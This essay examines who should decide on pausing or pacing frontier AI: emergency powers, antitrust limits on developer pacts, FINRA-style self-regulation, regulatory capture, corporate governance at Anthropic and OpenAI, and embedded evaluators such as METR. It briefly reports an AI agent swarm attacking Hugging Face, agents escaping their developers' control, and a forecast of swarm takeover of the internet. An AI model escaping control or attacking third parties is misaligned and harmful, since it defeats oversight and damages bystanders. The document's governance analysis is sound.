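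In *WHO decides on the exception?*, Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen describe a further danger, the "emergency trap". Once an organisation can define emergencies and direct the response, it can more easily treat the next problem as an emergency too. A body that could halt AI development over a dangerous cyber capability might later declare an emergency over job losses or political disinformation, which may be real problems but leave time for a vote.

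### A delay, a pact and an order

Anthropic's delay of its next model fails most of the four conditions, since the company itself declared the need for the delay, set no final date and will judge for itself when to resume. These failures aren't very serious, because Anthropic took no decision away from anyone else, and a company doesn't need an outside authority to confirm a danger before it pauses its own work.

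The conditions matter more when a company or government cites urgency as a reason to hurry. Trump has said "Whoever wins AI, wins", and Treasury Secretary Bessent said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter", according to The New Indian Express. On this view, losing the race would be a catastrophe, so there is no time to consult people about the risks of running it. This argument is harder to limit because a rival can always be close behind, so the urgency has no natural end date. It also exposes people to danger without giving them a say.

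A pact among three developers to cap their training until next summer would have an end date, but the same companies would declare the emergency, write the limit and decide whether to renew it. Renewal is the most worrying part, because whoever is ahead when the limit begins may stay ahead while it lasts, and so has a reason to conclude that the danger continues. The Security Council's permanent members were in a similar position, since they gained the most from the Council's new powers and could veto any attempt to repeal them.

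The developers could improve the agreement by letting a public body decide when the danger justifies it and by making the agreement lapse on a set date unless a legislature adopts it. This would still leave the public out at the start, but only for a known period.

A government order could meet all four conditions, but it doesn't automatically. In the United States, the president who declares a national emergency also uses the powers that follow. Each emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, but presidents have renewed the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 every year since. An expiry date does little to limit emergency powers if the person who holds them can postpone it alone. It would be safer for Congress to declare the emergency, the executive to impose the limit, and courts to hear complaints from anyone it harms.

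Kreuder-Sonnen warns that courts tend to defer to the executive in a crisis because the government has information they lack. With AI, the government may lack that information too, so Congress could formally declare an emergency while relying on developers to tell it that there was one.

### Who estimates the danger

The policy professional Aditya Sinha made the most direct objection in The New Indian Express in September. He began with the philosopher Hans Jonas's 1979 argument that when the stakes are irreversible, people should give more weight to bad forecasts than to good ones. Sinha replied that by that reasoning, a large enough possible loss would justify any pause, and "its size is asserted by the party seeking the pause". He compared this to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward in heaven makes belief in God a good bet however unlikely God is to exist.

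If a catastrophe would be a million times worse than a pause, a simple calculation justifies the pause even if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by only slightly more than one in a million. Nobody can measure a probability that small, so the result depends almost entirely on how bad the person calling for the pause says the catastrophe would be.

The objection doesn't show that the danger is small, and it applies to some of Amodei's claims more than others. METR investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved in the July attack, so nobody has to take Amodei's word for that. But his forecast that a more capable swarm could take over the internet is his own extrapolation. The money Anthropic loses by delaying is some evidence that it isn't exaggerating when it delays alone, but much weaker evidence when it asks for a limit on everybody.

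The same objection applies to people who want to go fast. A government that says losing to China would be a disaster is also judging for itself how serious its emergency is. In both cases, someone else should examine the evidence before anyone uses it to justify binding other people.

### Reversible delays and Collingridge's dilemma

Supporters of a delay can reply that they don't need an exact estimate, because a delay is reversible. Developers can resume training if the danger turns out to be imaginary, but if they race ahead and lose control of a model, they may never get another choice.

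Suppose a new model has a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous. It will bring benefits worth 100 if it is safe and do harm worth 1,000 if it isn't. A six-month delay would reduce the benefits to 90.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Go ahead now | 0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 1,000 = 78 |
| Wait, learn whether the model is dangerous, and shelve it if so | 0.98 × 90 = 88.2 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then go ahead | 0.98 × 90 − 0.02 × 1,000 = 68.2 |

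Waiting is the best choice if it reveals the danger and the worst if it reveals nothing. So even a reversible delay makes sense only if developers or evaluators learn something from it or use it to make the model safer. Amodei gave roughly this reason for rejecting the 2023 calls for a pause.

A delay also isn't reversible for everyone. A developer can restart a training run, but a patient may die waiting for a treatment, and a country that loses a technological lead may not regain it. Going ahead is sometimes reversible, since a company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, though it can't recall one that people have already downloaded. The reply is strongest when the delay is short and the danger is one that nobody could undo.

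The difficulty of timing such a delay is known as Collingridge's dilemma, after David Collingridge, who wrote about the control of technology. An article in Just Security explains that a technology is easy to control early on, but people don't yet know enough about its harms to justify slowing it down. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become costly and slow.

Amodei cites the dilemma to explain why Anthropic mainly supported transparency laws at first. He thought the dangers were still too uncertain for detailed rules, and that a law might miss the worst of them. By June 2026 he thought the risks had clearly arrived and called for binding regulation. The dilemma applies to mandates as well as to knowledge of the dangers. When he and others warned about AI early on, most policymakers saw it as something like another consumer app, so they had little reason to authorise a limit.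 Public demand for a limit grew as the technology became harder to restrain.

A delay can ease Collingridge's dilemma by giving people time to learn about a technology while it is still fairly easy to control. Collingridge advised keeping decisions about technology flexible or reversible instead of trying to predict every harm. Just Security notes the risk of acting only after the harm is done, and some harms from AI might be impossible to correct.

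His advice applies to limits on AI as well as to AI itself, since a badly designed limit can also become hard to remove. In a footnote, Amodei describes how safety requirements that barely matter can take up 95 per cent of a company's compliance work while bigger risks go unlisted. A company can correct such a mistake in its own policy much more easily than Congress can amend a statute. But it can drop a useful limit just as easily, and the people it protected have no vote on the change. A statute with an expiry date is a reasonable compromise, because it lapses unless lawmakers give it a new mandate.

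## Agreements between companies and industry self-regulation

Frontier developers could agree among themselves on a temporary limit long before a legislature finished debating one. Each would worry that the others might cheat, and even if they trusted each other, an agreement to slow down could break competition law.

### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 makes contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade" illegal. Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so since 1911 the courts have applied the section only to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff has to prove that separate companies made an agreement and that it restrains competition unreasonably.

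A company may therefore slow down on its own. Anthropic's six-week delay raises no problem under section 1 because Anthropic made the decision by itself. If Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to the same six-week delay, a court could ask whether the agreement was reasonable.

Courts condemn some agreements between rivals, such as those to fix prices or limit output, without considering any justification. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm an agreement does to competition against its benefits to competition. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies, warns that an agreement to pace AI development could look like an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. Executives who fix prices can go to prison for up to ten years, and private plaintiffs who win collect three times their losses.

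Developers would presumably answer that they were protecting the public. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees until a client had chosen one of them, so clients couldn't compare prices. The society argued that competing on price would tempt engineers to cut corners and design unsafe buildings.

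The Court refused to consider whether this was true. Under the rule of reason, defendants may argue that their agreement helps competition, but not that competition itself is bad for people. Justice Stevens pointed out that badly made cars, drugs and food are dangerous too, and that courts can't protect the public by giving manufacturers monopoly privileges. An industry that thinks it needs less competition has to make that argument to Congress.

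So the ruling is partly about who may decide to suspend competition. The Court found that the engineers weren't entitled to, but it didn't find that competition always makes people safe.

Antitrust law still often allows companies to adopt a common safety standard if it helps buyers, for example a test that lets customers compare models. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, questioned a panel of antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and one of them thought a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety under existing law. An agreement on when the next training run may start would be much harder to defend.

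Governments have also acted against companies for holding technology back. In 1969 the US government sued the main American carmakers for allegedly conspiring to delay devices that reduce pollution, and they settled that year. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Unlike those agreements, a pact to slow AI development would be meant to protect people from a dangerous technology. That is a large moral difference, but it wouldn't automatically make the pact legal.

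### The European exception

European competition law covers pacing more explicitly. Article 101(1) of the EU treaty lists agreements that limit "technical development" among those it prohibits. But Article 101(3) contains an exception for agreements that meet four conditions:

- They improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
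- They impose only restrictions that are indispensable to that benefit.
- They don't allow the companies to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

In 1999 the Commission used this exception to let nearly all of Europe's washing-machine makers agree to stop selling their least efficient models. It counted environmental benefits as well as savings on electricity bills. AI developers could reasonably cite the decision because it allowed competitors to withdraw a product partly to benefit people who hadn't bought one.

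A pacing pact would still have difficulty meeting the conditions. Its members would have to show that slower development counts as progress, which is possible if progress includes making models safer. If every frontier developer joined, the pact would work better, but the fourth condition would be harder to meet. The washing-machine makers at least continued to compete on price and everything else about their machines.

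European law can apply to American companies whose agreements affect European customers. A waiver from Washington wouldn't settle the matter in Brussels.

### The waiver sought in 2026

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". His plan requires more than that, because permission to discuss safety may not allow rivals to agree on a rate of progress. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broader exemption that would let them slow development together.

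OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and didn't need a waiver to do so. But according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, those discussions appeared to be about cooperating on safety, not about a broader agreement to slow down, so Lehane and Amodei could both be right.

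American antitrust officials have shown little support for an antitrust exemption for AI companies. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was giving his personal opinion, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, was friendlier. He thought existing law left room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, who enforced antitrust law under President Biden, didn't think AI companies needed an exemption either.

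None of this permits companies to agree on a slowdown. Woodward alluded to a 2014 policy statement under which companies may share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the statement doesn't necessarily cover coordination on the pace of development or the timing of releases. A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would likewise protect companies only when they share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to take their data. OpenAI could warn Anthropic that its own agents had escaped, but the bill wouldn't protect the two companies if they agreed to stop training.

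Congress already gives some protection to companies that do research together. Holland & Knight thinks this protection would only partly help an agreement to limit the pace of AI development, which makes sense because the companies would be promising to do less research.

Companies also lack up-to-date guidance. The antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and were still revising them when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel about them in July 2026. Until new ones appear, a company can describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department currently intends to challenge it. The department answers in a business review letter, which doesn't stop customers from suing. Most of the Chamber's panellists preferred guidance of this kind to an exemption. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive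 standards and calling them safety measures.

Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the four subscribers who sued in September accept that each company may slow down for safety and object only to the companies agreeing with each other to do so. Their evidence includes Amodei's essay and the public endorsements that Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis gave it the same day. This evidence looks weak, because endorsing an idea isn't the same as promising to carry it out, and none of the three named a rate.

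The subscribers would also have to show that they were harmed. In a separate case about Google's search agreements, a judge dismissed consumers' claims because the consumers had no evidence that better search would otherwise have been available, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). It could be just as hard to prove how good a model would have been when it was never trained.

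### A cartel in numbers

Competition law is so strict about these agreements because rivals can usually increase their profits by jointly producing less. Suppose two companies sell the same product. Each unit costs 10 to make, and the price is 100 minus the total number of units they sell.

If one company makes q units, the other earns most by making (90 − q)/2. When each makes 30, neither can earn more by changing its output alone. If they act together, their combined profit is highest when they make 45 units in total, and they can share that profit.

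| | Total output | Price | Profit of each company | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | 60 | 40 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Acting together | 45 | 55 | 1,012.50 | 1,012.50 |

The buyers' gain is the most they would have paid minus what they did pay. When the companies act together, they gain a total of 225 and buyers lose 787.50, with no improvement in the product.

Each company would do better by cheating. If one keeps to its half of the 45 units while the other secretly makes 33.75, the cheater earns about 1,139 and its partner about 759. Cartel members therefore need ways to watch each other. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* compares Amodei's outside evaluators to the published freight rates that stopped American railways from secretly undercutting each other. The comparison is fair up to a point, since monitoring that makes a safety agreement credible could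 also make a cartel credible. But because both need monitoring, its presence doesn't show that the companies are running a cartel.

### Limiting research instead of output

A limit on training would still let developers sell as much access to their existing models as they liked, at any price. Buyers would miss out on the improvements from further training, and the companies would save the cost of it. The American Conservative emphasises these savings, because training is expensive and developers now have to keep spending to avoid being overtaken.

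Suppose that training a new model would cost each company 800 and make buyers willing to pay 30 more per unit. The price would then be 130 minus total output. Neither company will risk skipping the training while the other goes ahead, so both train. Each sells 40 units at a price of 50 and earns 1,600, or 800 after paying for the training.

If the companies agree not to train, each goes back to earning 900. Together they earn 200 more, but the buyers' gain falls from 3,200 to 1,800, so the combined gain of companies and buyers falls by 1,200. Because the agreement lowers the price from 50 to 40, a regulator who looked only for high prices would miss the harm.

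Suppose the new model would also expose other people to harm with an expected cost of 2,000. The same agreement then makes people 800 better off overall, even though the companies still profit and their customers still lose. Critics therefore can't refute the case for a slowdown just by showing that Anthropic would make money from it. To answer them, Anthropic has to do more than point to the danger, because a cartel could use a real danger as an excuse.

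Factory production can harm outsiders just as research can, so a cartel of polluting factories might also make the air cleaner by producing less. But developers can use the delay from a research limit to make the next model safer, while the goods a cartel doesn't produce are just lost output.

A columnist in The New Indian Express pointed out that the July swarm attacked third parties rather than OpenAI's customers, so customers' choices don't reflect that kind of harm. This is a good argument for a common limit, but it is close to the one that failed in *Professional Engineers*, because developers would be asking a court to accept less competition in return for public safety.

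The form of the limit also affects whether it protects the leading company. Suppose the leader's model scores 100 on a capability scale and a follower's scores 80. A ceiling of 100 lets the follower catch up while the leader waits. If everyone may instead improve by 10 points a year, the gap stays at 20, so a leader that wanted to protect its position would prefer the second rule. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days applies only to models that advance the frontier, so it would seem to slow the leader more than its followers. This is some evidence against the idea that he designed it to keep rivals behind.

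### Self-regulatory organisations

Rival companies can make rules together more safely if a government authorises and supervises them. A self-regulatory organisation is an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members, usually under a public regulator. The example raised most often in 2026 was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms.

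FINRA is a private non-profit company funded mainly by fees and fines from the firms it regulates. Congress allowed bodies of this kind in 1938. Most firms that sell securities to the public must belong to FINRA, which can inspect, fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can change them. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2024 an appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision.

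Unlike a pact between developers, FINRA gets its authority from elected legislators, though through several steps, and can be overruled by somebody outside the industry.

Supervision can also protect a cartel. Brokers on the New York Stock Exchange, another self-regulatory organisation, fixed their minimum commissions for more than 180 years. The SEC supervised the exchange from 1934 but ended fixed commissions only in 1975. That year the Supreme Court held that this price-fixing, which would otherwise have been illegal, was immune from antitrust law because Congress had given the SEC power over the commissions.

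FINRA mostly regulates how brokers behave and doesn't decide how fast the securities industry may grow. A similar body for AI could test models for dangerous behaviour without having any right to set a common pace of development. Whoever created it would have to grant that power separately.

Dean Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, proposed a looser arrangement in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license several private bodies to certify developers, and developers could choose whether to join. A developer certified as meeting a heightened standard of care would get protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models.

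Ball argues that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, while competing licensed bodies could try different methods and let the government see which worked. He also thinks a licensed body could pass safety information between developers who might break antitrust law if they exchanged it themselves. Developers could choose the most lenient body, so he includes safeguards against this.

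His scheme suits safety practices much better than pace. A limit on pace has to apply to every developer. If bodies competing for members each set their own, developers would have a reason to join the one with the fastest limit. The reward is also a poor fit for the events of July. It protects developers from claims about customer misuse, but no customer told OpenAI's swarm to attack Hugging Face, so it wouldn't have covered the attack. A certifying body could still require better control of agents as a condition of membership, but a developer that disliked the condition could leave.

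### The self-regulator proposed in 2026

Hassabis proposed a new standards body for AI on 14 July, with Amodei's support, according to TRT Haber's *Musk ve Zuckerberg yapay zeka düzenleme planlarını geciktirmek için Trump ile görüştü*. The industry would pay for it, as brokers pay for FINRA. *Gang of 3* (Duprey, 2026) reports that the body would have evaluated frontier models before deployment.

The Trump administration circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation covering companies that make state-of-the-art models, but work on it stalled in late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

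The New Indian Express columnist wrote that three phone calls to Trump, from the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, killed the proposal in August. One of the calls is fairly well documented. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, cites a Politico report that Zuckerberg raised concerns with Trump by phone in the week of 17 August. But when her article came out on 4 September, the administration was still considering two options, a body like FINRA and a voluntary ratings scheme like Hollywood's.

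The Wall Street Journal published a fuller account on 17 September. NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang Convinced Trump* relays the Journal's report that the three men spoke to Trump separately and the administration then dropped the plan. Officials had told AI executives that chief executives' appeals to the president were making an agreement difficult. Accounts differ on the details. Duprey places the conversations in the week before 17 September, and TRT Haber describes private meetings in the Oval Office.

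The columnist is probably right that the three men helped to stop the proposal, but wrong that it had been abandoned by the end of August. It is also unclear whether all three telephoned. Their influence is hard to separate from that of David Sacks, a White House adviser who already favoured a lighter, voluntary approach. Semafor reported that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks had persuaded the White House to postpone a different executive order on AI in May.

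Musk suggested that the leading companies check each other's models before release instead. On 29 September, Trump and the companies signed a similar voluntary accord, which Musk described as "grading each other's homework", according to The Korea Times' *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate* (2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working on their own standards body. Altman told employees that the companies would have to create it without relying on the US government to lead, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Without a public supervisor, that body would lack what gives FINRA its mandate.

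### Capture and barriers to entry

Zuckerberg, Musk and Huang reportedly objected that the new body would give more power to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They were describing a form of capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it was set up to control. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argues that this is the normal result of regulation, because a few companies that each stand to gain a lot will organise and lobby, while millions of customers who each lose a little will not. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which hadn't allowed any new major airline to start since its creation in 1938.

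The American Conservative applies this to AI. Anthropic can afford safety rules more easily than a new company can, and developers of open-weight models, which compete with Anthropic on price, might find some rules impossible to meet. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to "a small group of commercially aligned companies" writing the rules under an antitrust waiver. Cohere competes with those companies, so he has an interest too, but his complaint is also about who gets to decide.

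Lawmakers can exempt small companies, for instance by applying rules only to developers above a certain revenue or amount of computing used in training. This answers much of the worry about costs. The American Conservative replies that a 1930s plan for industrial cartels also exempted firms with fewer than 50 employees. But exempt firms can undercut a cartel, so the exemption weakens it.

Exemptions are less helpful to a new company that wants to reach the frontier, because the rules begin to apply just as it becomes a serious competitor. Ball adds that a fixed threshold for models covers more companies every year, since capabilities that only the leaders have today soon become common. He would regulate the leading companies instead of models above a certain size. Lawmakers would have to keep the list of leading companies up to date, and those companies would have a strong incentive to lobby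 over who is on it.

Another reply is that Anthropic has hardly captured the government. The Pentagon blacklisted the company in March, and The New Indian Express columnist remarks that companies don't usually capture a regulator that is punishing them. Ferguson's suspicion of the waiver also suggests that Anthropic lacks such influence.

This is good evidence about the present administration but weaker evidence about a future regulator. A company can be on terrible terms with the Pentagon and still have great influence over a standards body that it funds and supplies with experts. Stigler's theory also doesn't require Anthropic to be the winner. Nvidia would sell fewer chips to developers in a slowdown, and Meta and SpaceX have committed enormous sums to data centres. Their chief executives opposed the proposed regulator, and the administration dropped it. Companies had lobbied on both sides,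 while customers and bystanders had no comparable access to the president.

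## To whom the companies answer

Customers and bystanders who dislike the pace of AI development don't have direct access to the president, so they need another way to hold a company accountable for it.

*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) divides accountability into a standard, information about conduct, and a sanction. Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new model for research gives outsiders a standard. To hold Anthropic to it, outsiders would also need to be able to detect a breach and penalize the company for it.

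For Grant and Keohane, accountability always comes after the act. They count an American president's veto as a check because it stops a bill from becoming law, and impeachment as a form of accountability because it punishes something an official has already done. The prospect of punishment can deter people beforehand, but only weakly when the worst result of hurrying AI development might leave nobody able to punish anyone.

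### Those who grant power and those who live with it

Grant and Keohane distinguish two views of who may hold the powerful to account. Under the delegation model it is the people who entrusted them with power, and under the participation model it is the people their decisions affect. People arguing about the World Bank often mix up the two. The Bank's officials say they answer to the governments that created it, while campaigners complain that it doesn't answer to the poor people its projects affect, and both are right. The difference is easy to miss within a democracy, because voters both grant the power and live with the results.

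The people who entrust a frontier developer with power barely overlap with the people its decisions affect. Shareholders entrust managers with the company, and Grant and Keohane see little reason to think shareholders will object when it gains at other people's expense. The pace of AI affects people everywhere, most of whom have not entrusted the company with anything.

Grant and Keohane found seven mechanisms of accountability in world politics. The first four in this table rely mostly on delegation and the other three on participation:

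| Mechanism | Who holds others to account | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors in the same organisation | Dismissal or a stalled career |
| Supervisory | One organisation over another, such as states over the World Bank | Limits on its actions, removal of its head |
| Fiscal | Whoever funds the organisation | A smaller budget |
| Legal | Courts | Anything from narrower powers to criminal penalties |
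| Market | Investors and consumers | Dearer capital, lost sales |
| Peer | Similar organisations | Loss of their cooperation |
| Reputational | The wider public and peers | Loss of prestige |

Companies answer to courts and regulators at home, but Grant and Keohane think that little except the market and reputation holds them accountable globally. By this measure, the World Bank, which critics often call unaccountable, is more accountable than most companies.

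### Boards, trusts and shareholders

A board of directors is the strongest check within a company's hierarchy because it can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors resigned, and the board gave in. Many of those employees had money at stake because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion.

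OpenAI reorganised in October 2025 under an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Both are elected, so voters in those two states have a very indirect say over the company. A safety committee of OpenAI's non-profit parent can halt the release of a model, but this power doesn't directly cover training or internal use. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask for changes to the agreement if the company's structure kept its share price down.

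Anthropic's arrangement is more elaborate. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. That leaves public shareholders with 49.9 per cent, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains, so they couldn't change the company's pace even if they all voted together.

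Anthropic's trust has five trustees, whom the company describes as insulated from any financial interest in it. They can't dismiss Amodei directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, but they could replace directors until the board was willing to dismiss him. A board can also decide when a training run starts, so the trustees' power to replace directors extends to decisions about pace as fully as to any others.

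But other people inside the company can override the trust. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explained that, as a failsafe, a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concluded from the 2026 prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is also using an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put Daniela Amodei, one of the founders, on the committee that nominates directors. She is the company's president and the chief executive's sister.

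Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce Anthropic's duty to consider people affected by its conduct, so the duty falls short of accountability on the participation model. In a listed company, they need stock worth at least $2 million, which was about 18,000 Anthropic shares at the opening price. A hospital administrator in Jakarta may be materially affected, but she can't sue unless she also owns enough stock. Courts also defer to directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest, so a shareholder would struggle to prove that a six-week delay was too short.

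On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment for as long as necessary and said "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. His protection from investors makes this promise more believable, because nobody can easily vote him out for losing money, but it would protect him just as well if he decided to hurry. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus showed that Anthropic wouldn't pace itself alone. Anthropic's six-week delay a month later is modest evidence against that reading.

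Financial pressure can influence a company even when shareholders can't outvote its founders. Anthropic has committed to spending about $900 billion on computing power and data centres, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. It needs fast-growing revenue to pay for that, which gives it a strong reason to keep releasing better models.

### Employees and customers

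Employees know more than any outsider about when a company plans to train a model and whether its safety work is finished. They can badly harm a company by leaving together, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do. But that threat took nearly the whole staff, and they used it to bring back the chief executive. A single worried researcher can do little more than resign. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, and on the day of the listing he spoke at a protest outside its headquarters, calling for a ban on self-improving AI.

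Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a professor of political economy, compares Anthropic to Frederick the Great, whose enlightened policies depended on him and didn't bind his successors. It proposes giving employees a formal power through an outside board of five to seven members, with which a company would contract. The board could delay a model's deployment by 90 days for an independent review, either on its own vote or on a petition from employees, and the company couldn't abolish it alone. This would be a real check on releases, but it would also have to cover training and internal use to affect the pace of development much.

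Customers mostly push developers to go faster. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to users disliking several of its models while OpenAI's new one impressed them. Anthropic's revenue still rose 45 per cent in three months, so the penalty for falling behind was mild. Customers could in principle boycott a reckless developer, as activists once urged shoppers to boycott Nike over its treatment of factory workers. But each customer would have to use a worse model, while everyone else would share the safety benefit.

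Reputation has a similar weakness. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. If so, a careless company suffers only part of the damage it does to the industry's reputation, and the rest falls on careful companies. This gives developers a reason to watch each other, but they can punish a competitor only by withholding cooperation it may not want.

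### What embedded evaluators can see

Outsiders can't judge a training schedule they know nothing about. Embedded evaluators are meant to solve this problem. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) quotes Amodei's promise in full. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models.

Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, six days after making the promise. Accenture's evaluators would follow Anthropic's decisions about building and deploying models and speak directly to employees, though the company said exact details were "still being worked out", according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

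METR's arrangement with Anthropic is more definite. In mid-October, Anthropic said six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries about architectural secrets leaking because evaluators may also work for its competitors. METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the work of these six employees.

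NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, subject to redactions |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Much as in the second tier |

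METR is in the third tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has only first-tier access, which it is using to check what Anthropic's August risk report concluded about chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish, so Anthropic seems to have accepted less control than it wanted. Some disputes will be hard to avoid, because details of how a company trains a model can be both trade secrets and evidence of danger.

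This kind of access could extend to decisions about pace. Evaluators who had followed Anthropic's plans since the summer could have told the public whether the company ever meant to start pretraining in November. They could also check whether it keeps to its 14-day wait. OpenAI has promised evaluators similar access, which would help address its complaint that it can't tell what safety standards its competitors follow.

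### Who pays them and who can send them away

Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly, though it says the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or from governments. The American Conservative says that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years, but according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, each company expects to invest at least that much.

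METR is using its own funds and says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics including David Sacks question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The American Conservative reports, for example, that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei. METR's statement and this complaint can both be true. An indirect tie like this is a good reason to want more than one evaluator, though it is no evidence that METR has softened a finding.

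On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter arguing that an evaluator is independent only if frontier companies don't own or govern it, don't pay it according to what it finds, and have no other significant business with it. METR appears to meet these conditions. Accenture has more difficulty meeting the last one, because in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic that included training about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. Clubic reports that Anthropic itself requires evaluators to be financially independent of the company, which is hard to reconcile with paying Accenture directly.

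Karpf thinks that even honest evaluators will be in a weak position. He sees Anthropic advertising entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth as much for similar work at the next desk, he expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic, and if they earn the same, the money will come from funders with a deep interest in the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $52 million, more than half of it for work other than auditing. The comparison fits a paid consultant much better than it fits METR. (Accenture grew out of Andersen's consulting business, but separated from it before Enron collapsed.)

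Anthropic prefers to compare its evaluators to bank examiners. A large bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider, so regulators put examiners inside it. Anthropic admits that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference, as Karpf points out, is that the government requires banks to have examiners. National banks pay for much of their own supervision through compulsory fees, so examiners can be independent even when the industry funds them. But a bank can't pick its examiner, withhold the fee or end the examination.

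Anthropic chose its evaluators. The blogger SE Gyges, whom Karpf quotes, writes that METR "has no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". Anthropic would look very bad if it expelled METR after a critical report, which may protect the evaluators as long as people are paying attention. The risk to its reputation would do less to stop the company from quietly choosing another evaluator when an agreement ran out.

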